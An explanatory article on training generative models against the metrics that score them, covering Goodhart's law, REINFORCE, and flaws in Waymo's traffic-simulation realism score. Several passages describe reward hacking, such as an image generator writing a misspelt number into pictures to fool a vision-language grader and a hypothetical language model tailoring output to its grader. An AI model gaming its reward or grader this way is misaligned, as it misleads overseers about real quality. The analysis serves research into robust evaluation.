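# Training a generative model on the metric that scores it: how the score can rise without the quality, and what guards against it

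## Metrics, rewards and Goodhart's law

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and then produces new items of the same kind, such as photographs, sentences, molecules or a few seconds of traffic at a junction. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over possible outputs, and running it draws a sample from that distribution. One complete sample, such as one simulated future of the junction, is called a rollout. Developers usually train the model on one objective, most often maximizing the probability it assigns to the training examples, and then judge it by a different number, the evaluation metric.

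Some groups now train generative models directly on the metric used to judge them. *RLFTSim* (2026) fine-tunes a traffic simulator toward the realism meta-metric (RMM), the official score of a public driving-simulation benchmark. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators to lower the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between a set of real images and a set of generated ones. The scores improved in both cases, but it is harder to tell whether the models improved as much. That depends on what the metric measures and how training on it affects the metric.

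### Why quality is hard to measure

One can judge a classifier by counting its right answers, but a generator has no answer key, because countless different pictures would satisfy a request for a dog on the moon. People also want two things from a generator, which *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) separates into fidelity (whether the outputs look real) and diversity (whether they cover the full range of real data). A model that produces the same flawless dog every time has fidelity without diversity, while another might produce every breed but blur them all. A single combined score can be the same for both models.

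Likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real examples it has not seen, is a surprisingly poor measure of the quality of its outputs. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes a model that produces white noise 99% of the time and excellent outputs 1% of the time. This model still assigns every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that a flawless model would, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. The log-likelihood of a large image can run into the thousands, which makes a difference of 4.6 negligible.

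Researchers use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the quality people care about. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Position* that a proxy makes sense only where the real target is impractical to measure. They tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics with simple checks that had known answers, such as deleting nine of the ten clusters in a dataset, and every metric failed many of them.

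A sample-level metric scores each output separately. One example is the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model fitted to 176,000 human ratings, which estimates how attractive an image is. A distribution-level metric such as FID compares a whole set of outputs with real data, so a single image has no FID. A sample-level reward does nothing to discourage repetition, because a hundred copies of one attractive picture can get the same average score as a hundred different attractive pictures. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) shows an image generator trained on such a reward collapsing in diversity and producing odd rainbow patterns. Distribution-level metrics can detect repetition, but they miss some other differences. Vashist and colleagues drew two plainly different pentagons of points with the same mean and covariance. The Fréchet distance between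 them, calculated with the formula behind FID, is exactly 0.

### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning can use almost any score as a training signal. The model generates outputs, and each output's score on the metric serves as its reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. This process repeats with new outputs from the updated model.

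Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule, REINFORCE. For an output x with reward r, it changes the parameters by

α (r − b) ∇ log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to x, and ∇ log p(x) is the direction in parameter space that makes x more probable. The step size is α, and b is a baseline, for example the average of recent rewards. Williams proved that these noisy steps point the right way on average:

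∇ E[r] = E[(r − b) ∇ log p(x)]

Expected reward is the sum of p(x) r(x) over all outputs, so its gradient is the sum of r(x) ∇p(x). Since ∇p(x) equals p(x) ∇ log p(x), the gradient is also the average of r(x) ∇ log p(x) over the model's own samples. Subtracting the baseline from r(x) doesn't change this average, because probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇ log p(x) zero. The calculation doesn't use the gradient of the reward, so the metric can be a file size or a human vote.

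Suppose a model has only two outputs, a sharp picture with a reward of 1 and a blurred one with a reward of 0. A single parameter w sets the probability p of the sharp picture through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−w), and p starts at 0.2. At that point ∇ log p(x) is 1 − p = 0.8 for the sharp picture and −p = −0.2 for the blurred one. With no baseline and α = 1, a sharp sample raises w by 0.8, which lifts p from 0.20 to about 0.36, and a blurred sample changes nothing. The average step is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which equals the slope of the expected reward. With a baseline of 0.2, a sharp sample raises w by 0.64 and a blurred one raises it by 0.04. The average step is still 0.16, but the model now also learns from blurred samples, and the steps vary less.

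Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied the rule to a text-to-image model. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small random steps, 50 in their experiments. The probability of the finished picture is intractable, but each step's probability can be computed, so they summed ∇ log p over the steps and multiplied the sum by the reward of the final image. When they used the aesthetics predictor as the reward, the model shifted from producing naturalistic images to producing artistic drawings.

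### How far the model has moved

Training of this kind pulls the model away from the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model P and a reference model Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is the average logarithm of the factor by which training changed an output's probability, taken over the trained model's outputs. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

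In the two-picture example, the reference model produces the sharp picture with probability 0.2. If training raises that to 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. If the trained model produces only sharp pictures, the divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. The order of P and Q matters, since swapping them in the first case gives about 0.19 nats. If the trained model can produce something that the reference model never could, the divergence is infinite.

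### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms, which often occur together.

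Regressional Goodhart is the unavoidable form of Goodhart's law. An imperfect metric measures quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score selects for both. The image generator with the best score out of a hundred is probably good, but noise probably raised its score too.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the model's outputs into a range where the old relation between metric and quality no longer holds. Among ordinary photographs, a large JPEG file tends to mean a detailed picture, but when Black and colleagues trained their generator to maximise file size, as a test of the algorithm, it produced high-frequency noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp.

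Causal Goodhart arises when metric and quality are correlated for an indirect reason and acting on the metric breaks the link. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned scorer may treat length as a sign of quality. Training against such a scorer then produces longer answers that are no better.

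Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. For example, a language model whose goals differed from its developers' could work out how the grader assigns scores and tailor its output to score well.

In practice, one failure can resemble more than one type of Goodhart's law. Black and colleagues also trained their generator on prompts that asked for a given number of animals. A vision-language model called LLaVA read each picture to supply the reward. The generator learned to write the number into the image instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this is closest to metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart in which the metric changes and the goal does not. It is also what a cheat would do, though an image generator has no intention to deceive anyone.

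### Why the highest score carries a large error

A model's score is its quality plus an error. Suppose there are nine models, one for each combination of a quality of 1, 2 or 3 with an error of −1, 0 or +1. The error averages zero, so the metric is unbiased. We then keep the three models with the highest scores.

| Score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +1 |

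Their average score is 3.33 and their average quality only 2.67. The rest, 0.67, is error that the selection itself brought in.

The score overstates the winner's quality by more when there are more candidates. Suppose each model's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone picks the best-scoring of a thousand models, the winner scores about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. The selection was still worth doing because 2.3 is far above the average quality, although the best model in the pool has a quality of about 3.2. Anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it here by halving the score to estimate quality, and *Embedded Agency* accordingly treats the regressional form as the easiest to beat.

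That remedy can fail when the metric makes rare but large errors. Suppose the metric is exactly right for 999 of the thousand models and overrates one, chosen at random, by 10 points. The errors are now much smaller overall, yet the highest score almost always belongs to the overrated model. Its expected quality is only average, so the selection achieves nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more generally that the tail of the error distribution determines whether pushing the metric further becomes useless for the goal or harmful to it. Harm follows when the outputs with the largest errors are also bad ones, like the pictures of pure noise. An average correlation between a metric and human judgement is therefore weak evidence of whether the metric is safe to optimise. The rare large errors matter more, and a validation study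 on ordinary outputs is likely to miss them.

Reinforcement learning amounts to selection repeated many times. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gains from optimising language models against a learned reward closely follow the mathematics of using noisy information to pick the best of many independent draws from a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues had earlier used a fixed reward model to stand in for true quality, and trained against a second reward model that imitated it. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the score from the fixed model first rose, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then fell. Overoptimisation is training on a proxy past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving.

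### Overfitting, and what is not overfitting

People use the word "overfitting" for three different problems, and a check that catches one can miss another.

A model overfits its training data when it memorises the examples. The extreme case, from *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), is a lookup table that stores training images and returns them. The images look convincing, but the table assigns a poor likelihood to images it has not stored. Comparing outputs with the training set, or measuring likelihood on unseen data, exposes the problem. FID alone may not, because copied photographs can match the statistics of real ones.

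A model can overfit to a test set without ever training on the test examples. If a team scores two hundred versions of a model on the same thousand prompts and publishes the best one, part of its lead is luck with those prompts, for the same reason as in the pool of a thousand models. Scoring the chosen version again on a fresh set of prompts removes the advantage it got from that luck.

Fresh data does not remove exploitation of the metric, because the error lies in the scoring rule. A generator that has learned to write a misspelt "six" above the wrong number of turtles can write a misspelt "seven" above the wrong number of rabbits and be rewarded again. Black and colleagues found that their aesthetic-score gains carried over very well to animals absent from training. But a trick can generalise as well as a skill, so only a different way of judging the outputs can show which of the two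 produced a high reward on new prompts.

### What a benchmark loses when it becomes the reward

A high benchmark score is evidence of quality only to the extent that a mediocre model would be unlikely to get it. Suppose that, when nobody trains on a benchmark, a real improvement raises the score 90% of the time and a worthless change raises it 10% of the time. Someone who began with even odds should then be 90% confident, after seeing the score rise, that the model has improved. If the benchmark is instead used as the training reward, training pushes the score up by whatever route is available. A real improvement might then raise the score 95% of the time and a worthless change 90% of the time, so the same rise would justify only 51% confidence. The model may well have improved, perhaps by a lot, but the score is no longer a good way to tell.

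Earlier validation of a metric does not automatically carry over to a model trained on it. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* discusses an experiment in which models with higher likelihood also produced samples that more often fooled human observers. All the models in that experiment had trained on closely related objectives, and the paper warns that the correlation may disappear for models optimised for something else. The same caution applies to any metric validated on models that were not trained to maximise it.

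Independent evidence has to come from a held-out metric, one not used in training or in choosing the final model. In a small test of this kind, Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward, a learned score of human preference, and also tracked the LAION aesthetic score, which they did not use in training. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 reward queries, a sign of overoptimisation that the reward could not have shown. However, the aesthetic score does not measure whether an image has the right number of wolves, so it could have missed errors of that kind.

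## What the traffic realism score measures and what it misses

Developers of self-driving cars test new software in simulated traffic before putting it on the road. Replaying recorded traffic is a poor test because the recorded drivers can't react if the new software brakes earlier or changes lanes, so the simulation needs road users that respond as people would. In 2023 the self-driving company Waymo opened a public contest to build them, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its scoring rule, the realism meta-metric (RMM).

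*RLFTSim* trains a simulator on the RMM. Before such training, one can score drivers with known faults and work out from the formula which behaviour would score highest.

### From 32 simulated futures to one number

Each test scene is about nine seconds of real traffic. The simulator receives the map and the first second, then moves every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene, up to 128 of them, through the next eight seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. It does this 32 times, with some randomness each time, and the team uploads the 32 rollouts. Waymo keeps the endings of the test scenes secret, and the contest rules in its *Sim Agents* allow a team to submit to the test set only three times every 30 days. This limits how much a team can benefit from luck on the test scenes.

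The road users in a scene could have acted differently from the same starting point, but only one outcome was recorded. Waymo therefore treats the task as distribution matching, meaning that the recorded outcome should be probable under the simulator. Nobody can calculate that probability directly, because the teams submit samples, and 32 samples are too few to cover all the numbers that describe a whole scene. Montali and colleagues instead reduce each road user's movement to a few simple features and score each feature separately. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the features and weights of the 2025 version.

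| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Linear speed | 0.05 |
| Linear acceleration | 0.05 |
| Angular speed (how fast the heading changes) | 0.05 |
| Angular acceleration | 0.05 |
| Collision with another road user, yes or no | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Time to collision at constant speed, vehicles only | 0.10 |
| Leaving the drivable area, yes or no | 0.25 |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
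| Running a red light, yes or no, vehicles only | 0.05 |

Collisions and off-road driving together make up half of the score's weight, while the four measures of how a road user moves together make up a fifth. In 2023, collisions and off-road driving each had only twice the weight of any other measure. Montali and colleagues justified that extra weight as a way to promote safety.

For linear speed, 32 rollouts of 80 steps give 2,560 readings for each car. The scoring program sorts these into bins (*RLFTSim* describes 20) and treats the share of readings in each bin as that bin's probability. A small constant added to every bin keeps empty bins from having a probability of zero. The program then finds the bin for each of the car's 80 recorded speeds and takes the geometric mean of the 80 probabilities. For collisions, each rollout gives a single yes or no. If a car collides in 8 of the 32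 rollouts, its collision probability is 0.25, and if the real car had no collision, the likelihood of that outcome is 0.75.

*RLFTSim* writes the score of one scene as

RMM = Σ_d w_d [ Π_(a,t) P_d,a(k*_d,a,t) ]^(1/|V|)

Here d runs over the features, and w_d is the weight of feature d. P_d,a is the histogram of feature d for road user a, and k*_d,a,t is the bin that contains the recorded value at time t. V is the set of all valid pairs of road user and time step, so the bracket with its exponent is a geometric mean. The contest score is the ordinary average of this number over all scenes.

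### Why a perfect copy does not score 1

Suppose a car waits at a red light for four seconds, rolls slowly for two and drives fast for two. For simplicity, assume the program reads its speed once a second and sorts the readings into "stopped", "slow" and "fast" bins. If a simulator copies the recording in all 32 rollouts, half its readings fall in the "stopped" bin and a quarter in each of the others. Its speed score is the geometric mean of these shares over the eight recorded readings, (0.5⁴ × 0.25⁴)^(1/8), or 0.354.

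| Simulated car | Stopped | Slow | Fast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.354 |
| Drives first, then stands for four seconds | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.354 |
| Spends equal time in each bin | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| Never moves (with a smoothing constant of 0.1) | 0.999 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The copy matches the future exactly but scores only 0.354, because the histogram records how often the car stood still but not when. A simulated car that drives off at once and then stops gets the same score. Montali and colleagues deliberately pooled the time steps, because with a separate histogram for each one, a simulated driver who pulled away a second later than the real one would score badly.

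For one car and one pooled feature, the score splits into two factors:

e^(−H) × e^(−KL)

H is the entropy of the recorded readings, which grows as they spread over more bins, and KL is the divergence of the simulated shares from the recorded ones. The simulator can't affect the first factor. In the example, equal time in each bin gives a divergence of 0.059 and a score of 0.354 × 0.943 = 0.333. The second factor reaches 1 when the simulated shares match the recorded ones, so no simulator can beat an exact copy by more than the trivial amount that smoothing allows. The copy's score depends on the scene. A car that stands still for all eight seconds has an entropy of zero, so copying it scores 1.

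The oracle score is what the recorded trajectories get when submitted as all 32 rollouts. In 2023 Montali and colleagues obtained 0.722, with likelihoods of 1.000 for collisions and off-road driving, 0.561 for linear speed and 0.330 for linear acceleration. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, the documentation of an open-source copy of the scoring program, gives newer scores of 0.832 on 229 hand-picked scenes and 0.833 on a set of 10,000. Most of the rise since 2023 comes from heavier weights on collisions and off-road driving. Applying the 2025 weights to the 2023 likelihoods, with a perfect result for red lights, gives 0.82. On the 229 scenes, the oracle averages 0.606 on the kinematic features, which have only a fifth of the weight but cause nearly half of the shortfall from 1.

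A real simulator can't be expected to reach 0.83, because the oracle has access to the future. One second of driving often doesn't reveal whether a car will turn left, so even a simulator with perfect knowledge of how people drive would score below the oracle by some unknown amount. The eight leading models that Pei and colleagues compare score between 0.7814 and 0.7858. Part of the gap between those scores and 0.83 comes from flaws in the models and part from uncertainty about what drivers will do, but the score doesn't show how much comes from each.

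### Scoring drivers with known faults

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Daphne Cornelisse, who works on PufferDrive, tested the scoring rule with checks much like those that Räisä and colleagues applied to fidelity and diversity metrics. She began with scenes in which the recorded road users neither collide nor leave the road. The exact copy scored 0.820 on these scenes, and a policy that acts at random scored 0.454. Most of the scale below 0.45 is therefore little use for comparing serious simulators, and a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that a simulator is 78% realistic. The score for random behavior also depends on what "random" means. Montali's random agents, which jump between arbitrary positions, scored 0.155 under the 2023 rules.

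Cornelisse then took the 32 exact copies and switched on collision flags without changing how anyone moved. One collision in every rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. That drop of 0.25 is the entire weight of the collision term, because the simulator now gave almost no probability to the real outcome, a drive without a collision. In a second version, she put all the collisions into a single rollout, at more and more time steps. The score hardly changed, because a collision in one rollout of 32 still leaves a likelihood of 31/32 for the real outcome. That lowers the score by about 0.008, and further collisions in the same rollout have no effect.

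A yes-or-no collision term is defensible if the question is how often cars crash. But it counts a brushed mirror as much as a pile-up, so a simulator with a few catastrophic rollouts can outscore one with many light scrapes. A developer who trained on the score would have no incentive to reduce the severity of the crashes that remained.

The features that use histograms ignore timing. Cornelisse points out that a policy that accelerates hard early in the drive can score the same as one that does so later. The program also scores each feature separately, so it misses how the features combine. A car that slows down on an empty road and speeds up beside a pedestrian could have the same histograms of speed and distance as a careful driver. Vashist and colleagues showed the same weakness in the Fréchet distance with their two pentagons. The bins also have hard edges, so a small change in distance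 can move a reading into a bin with a much lower probability. Cornelisse was surprised by the size of some of these jumps but unsure how much they affect final scores.

### Errors in the recordings

The oracle copies the recordings, including their mistakes, so its perfect likelihood for collisions doesn't prove that the recordings are right. Cornelisse sampled 5,000 scenes from Waymo's training data and found that, on average, 4.2% of trajectories had at least one collision and 16.3% left the road at least once. She included only the road users that Waymo marks for prediction, whose labels are less noisy than the rest.

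She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors because the dataset contains ordinary driving. That is hard to dispute, since one road user in 24 crashing within nine seconds is far too many for ordinary driving. An automatic perception system produced the positions and sizes in the data, and if it draws the boxes around two cars slightly too large, the cars will appear to overlap when they pass or park close together. The off-road figure is harder to interpret, because a car can actually drive onto ground that the map leaves out.

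To test how these labels affect the score, Cornelisse compared two hypothetical policies on 5,000 training scenes. One copied the recordings exactly. The other, which she calls superhuman, followed the same paths but had all collision and off-road flags switched off. The superhuman policy scored 0.72, far below the exact copy, and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. That ranking is only a rough guide, because the leaderboard uses other scenes and Waymo's own program. But the two policies differ only in the flags, so the whole gap in score comes from not reproducing collisions and off-road events, most of which never happened.

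### Realistic driving and good driving

The obvious reply to the experiment is that the benchmark is meant to measure realism, not good driving. Montali and colleagues define realistic agents as those that match the distribution of real scenarios, and real drivers get distracted and occasionally crash. Some of the first contestants filtered out simulated futures with collisions, which the paper describes as trimming the tail of the distribution. If a car company tests its software only among flawless drivers, it will learn little about how the software performs around bad ones.

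Cornelisse accepts that the benchmark's stated aim is distribution matching, but replies that simulated road users are also engineering tools, and that a score mixing ordinary driving with failures makes faults hard to diagnose. She would make collisions and off-road events hard constraints and score human-likeness separately. That goes too far for a simulator that must include the occasional real crash. But the defence of the benchmark is also incomplete, because it justifies reproducing crashes that happened, not overlapping boxes. It also doesn't answer the complaints about timing and severity, which have distributions in real driving that the score doesn't measure.

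A policy can score higher on realism while driving less safely. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART, a model that imitates recorded driving, with policies trained by self-play, in which simulated cars learn by trial and error among copies of themselves. SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, had the highest realism score (RMM) at 0.755, although it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. Self-play with some human data scored 0.725, and plain self-play scored 0.68. Plain self-play lost most on speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, so its lower score does reflect that its cars move unlike people. The ranking is sensible for someone who wants human-like traffic, but someone choosing a policy to drive a car would want the opposite order.

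### Which behaviour scores highest

A simulator can't know in advance which recorded car will have a collision label, so it has to choose how often its own cars collide. Suppose that 4% of recorded cars have such a label and that the score is simply the probability the simulator gave to what happened. A calibrated simulator, one whose cars collide in 4% of rollouts, gives probability 0.04 to a collision and 0.96 to a drive without one. Its expected score is

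0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9232

A simulator that never produces a collision scores 0 on the 4% of cars labelled as colliding and 1 on the rest, for an expected score of 0.96. The expected score is a linear function of the simulated collision rate, so it is highest when that rate is either 0 or 100%. Matching the real rate is optimal only if the real rate is 0, 50% or 100%.

Taking logarithms before averaging would remove the problem. A forecaster of yes-or-no events gets the best average log-probability by stating the true rate, even though each forecast is checked against only one outcome. One recorded future per scene is therefore enough if there are many scenes and the scoring rule is right, which answers Cornelisse's complaint that the benchmark compares 32 rollouts with a single recorded future. Montali and colleagues start from this ideal, the average log-likelihood over scenes,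 but their final formula turns the logarithms back into probabilities within each scene before averaging them, so stating the true rate is no longer guaranteed to score best.

How much this matters depends on how the program combines values for the road users in a scene, and the published accounts disagree. Montali's formula takes a geometric mean over time steps and an arithmetic mean over scenes, but doesn't include road users. *RLFTSim*'s formula takes one geometric mean over road users and time steps together. Cornelisse describes an arithmetic mean over both. In notes on a correction to PufferDrive's code, Cornelisse (2026) again wrote that the official program "exponentiates first and then averages", but an automatic summary of the correction describes the reverse order. Her account conflicts with Montali's formula on time steps, which makes a geometric mean over road users more likely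 too, but not certain.

With a geometric mean, the incentive to avoid collisions altogether disappears. Let each of n road users independently have a collision label with probability p, and let the simulator give each a collision probability of q. The expected score of the scene is

[ p q^(1/n) + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(1/n) ]^n

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best q:

q / (1 − q) = [ p / (1 − p) ]^(n/(n − 1))

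For p = 4%, the best rate is 0.2% with two road users, about 2.7% with nine, and 3.6% with thirty. The best policy therefore has fewer collisions than the recordings, by a margin that shrinks as scenes get busier. The labels are not independent, since two overlapping boxes give both cars a collision. This effectively reduces n, which lowers the best rate further.

By the same formula, if each of nine drivers has a 30% chance of turning, the simulated turning rate that scores best is about 28%, so a simulator should vary its rollouts almost as much as people vary. This fits Montali and colleagues' finding that 32 varied rollouts from one model scored 11% higher than 32 repetitions of its most likely prediction.

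The calculation so far treats q as known exactly, but the program estimates it from 32 rollouts. If a car collides in none of them, the smoothing constant alone determines its estimated collision probability. Montali and colleagues give that constant as 0.1, whereas PufferDrive's code uses 0.001 for collisions. Repeating the calculation for nine independent road users, with 32 random rollouts each, gives the following expected values of the collision term.

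| Smoothing constant | Never collides | Collides at the true 4% | Best collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 3.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 5.8% |

With the smaller constant, the simulator that scores best has more collisions than the recordings. Missing a recorded collision in every rollout lowers the score so much that adding a few extra collisions across the rollouts raises it on average. The constant therefore determines whether training on the score should make the traffic safer or more dangerous than the data, though few users of the benchmark would think about this setting.

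The superhuman policy's score of 0.72 is consistent with this, because Cornelisse compared it with a copy that had information about which cars had a label. A collision-free policy scores lower than that copy under either kind of average. With an arithmetic mean over road users, the loss would be only about 0.05 (0.25 × 4.2% for collisions plus 0.25 × 16.3% for off-road events). If the exact copy scored between 0.82 and 0.83, as it did on other scenes, the reported loss was around 0.10. A geometric mean easily explains a larger loss. With the smaller smoothing constant, one missed label among nine road users lowers the scene's collision term to 0.32, compared with 0.89 under an arithmetic mean. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the version of PufferDrive's program she used took the geometric mean.

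A trained simulator will fall between the blind guesser in these calculations and a copy made with full knowledge of the future. Some labelling errors are predictable from the first second of a scene, for example when two parked cars already overlap, or when a car is about to enter a driveway that the map doesn't show. A model can raise its score by reproducing those errors in the right places, without any knowledge of the future.

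## Turning a benchmark score into a training signal

REINFORCE needs a reward for each output, but the RMM gives one number for 32 rollouts, and FID usually gives one number for 50,000 images. The simplest solution is to give every output the score of its whole group. This is mathematically valid because the group can be treated as one large output whose log-probability is the sum of its members' log-probabilities. However, the shared score is a noisy reward for each individual output. A careful rollout grouped with three reckless ones gets a low reward, and training makes it less likely.

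A plain average of N independent scores illustrates the size of the problem. The other N − 1 members of the group together move the average √(N − 1) times as much as any one member does, which is 1.7 times as much in a group of four, 5.6 times in a group of 32 and 224 times in a set of 50,000.

The problem is older than generative models. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied teams of learning agents that share one team score, and proposed what later work calls difference rewards. Each agent's reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent:

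D_i = F − F_−i

Here F is the score of the whole group and F_−i is the score with member i removed.

### Leaving one rollout out

*RLFTSim* uses a close relative of this reward, the meta-metric leave-one-out (MLOO). For a group of N rollouts, it computes the RMM N times, leaving out a different rollout each time. The reward of rollout i is the mean of all these scores minus the score without i:

R_i = (1/N) Σ_j RMM_−j − RMM_−i

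Take four rollouts of one scene. The mean of the four leave-one-out scores below is 0.780.

| Rollout left out | RMM of the other three | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.780 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.776 | +0.004 |
| 3 | 0.784 | −0.004 |
| 4 | 0.780 | 0 |

The group does worse without rollout 2 and better without rollout 3, so rollout 2 gets a positive reward and rollout 3 a negative one. If all four together score 0.782, Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards would be 0.002, 0.006, −0.002 and 0.002. Both methods rank the rollouts the same way, but MLOO shifts the rewards so that they add up to zero.

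*RLFTSim* proves that this reward gives REINFORCE the right gradient on average. The update is the sum of s_i R_i over the group, where s_i is ∇ log p of rollout i and averages to zero over the model's own samples.

1. Consider the subtracted part, s_i × RMM_−i. The score RMM_−i comes only from the other rollouts, which are independent of rollout i. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, and s_i averages zero. This part disappears, exactly as a baseline does.
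2. What remains is the mean over j of RMM_−j × (s_1 + … + s_N). The term s_j drops out for the same reason as before. The other s terms add up to the gradient of the log-probability of the N − 1 rollouts that RMM_−j scores, so by Williams's rule the average is ∇E[RMM_−j].
3. The rollouts are interchangeable, so E[RMM_−j] is the same for every j. It is the expected RMM of a group of N − 1 rollouts.

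On average, the update therefore points towards a higher expected RMM for N − 1 rollouts. The same argument applied to D_i gives the gradient for all N rollouts.

The proof uses no property of the RMM, so it would work equally well for a terrible metric. It guarantees only that training targets the metric. Leaving a rollout out changes how training estimates the gradient but hardly changes what training maximises. All the rewards are differences between RMM scores, so replacing a rollout with one that has the same feature histograms leaves every reward in the group unchanged. The reward therefore shares the RMM's blind spots for timing and crash severity, and the model can still raise its reward by reproducing predictable labelling errors. *RLFTSim*'s conference slides list the limits of the RMM and possible reward hacking as subjects for further work.

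### Smaller variance and clearer signal

*RLFTSim* compares MLOO with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an established method that scores each output alone and uses the mean score of the others as the baseline:

R_i = r_i − (1/(N − 1)) Σ_(j≠i) r_j

In this comparison, r_i is the RMM of rollout i scored as if it were the whole submission. With T time steps per rollout, *RLFTSim* derives a variance proportional to 1/(N²T) for MLOO and 1/T for RLOO. In measurements on a pre-trained simulator, the variance of MLOO follows the 1/N² curve, while the variance of RLOO levels off as N grows. The paper concludes that MLOO gives more stable gradients.

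That conclusion doesn't follow from the variance alone, because a single rollout's effect on the group score also shrinks as the group grows. Suppose again that the metric is a plain average of individual scores f_i, with group mean f̄. A little algebra gives

MLOO reward = (f_i − f̄) / (N − 1)

RLOO reward = N (f_i − f̄) / (N − 1)

The two rewards differ only by a factor of N. In the example with four rollouts, the leave-one-out scores would correspond to individual scores of 0.780, 0.792, 0.768 and 0.780. RLOO would then give rollout 2 a reward of 0.016, four times the 0.004 from MLOO. The variance of MLOO is lower by a factor of 16, but so is the square of the signal, and multiplying the learning rate by four would make the two methods the same. *RLFTSim* trains with Adam, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient anyway. For a metric of this kind, the factor of 1/N² comes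 only from rescaling the reward, though a smaller reward does count for less against a fixed KL penalty.

The derivation also treats the time steps as independent, which *RLFTSim* describes as a deliberate simplification. A car's speed barely changes in a tenth of a second, so 80 readings contain far less information than 80 independent ones would, and the factor of 1/T is too optimistic. The dependence on N is better justified because the rollouts are independent.

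A better argument for MLOO is that it removes most of the noise that the other group members add to a rollout's reward when every rollout gets the group's score. Difference rewards were meant to solve the same problem. *RLFTSim*'s experiments don't compare MLOO with this shared score, so they don't show how much MLOO's noise reduction helps in traffic.

The other argument is that RLOO optimises a different objective from the RMM. The RMM pools all rollouts into one histogram before scoring them, whereas RLOO maximises the expected score of a single rollout, which can't show variety. If a yes-or-no event happens in 30% of recordings, a single rollout either contains it or doesn't, so its expected score is linear in the simulated rate and highest when the event never happens, as in the simplest collision example. A group of rollouts can earn credit for covering both outcomes. In practice, the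 two rewards led to final RMM scores only 0.001 apart, so either this effect is small for the features that the RMM measures or the training run was too short to show it.

### Training on four rollouts, testing on 32

*RLFTSim* notes that, for large N, a target of N − 1 rollouts is negligibly different from one of N. But it trains with groups of four, after trying two, four, six and eight, so training maximises the expected RMM of three rollouts, while the benchmark scores groups of 32.

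This matters a good deal for rare events. The earlier calculation for collisions assumed nine independent road users, each with a 4% chance of a collision label, a geometric mean over road users, and a simulator that can't identify which of them has the label. Repeating the calculation for groups of three gives a different best policy.

| Smoothing constant | Rollouts scored | Never collides | Collides at the true 4% | Best collision rate |
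|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 3.1% |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 32 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 5.8% |

In a group of three, one simulated collision raises that car's estimated collision probability to about a third, which brings a large penalty in the 96% of cases where the recorded car has no collision. In a group of 32, the same collision raises the estimate to only about 3%. This adds only a small penalty when the recorded car has no collision, and it reduces the penalty when the recorded car does collide.

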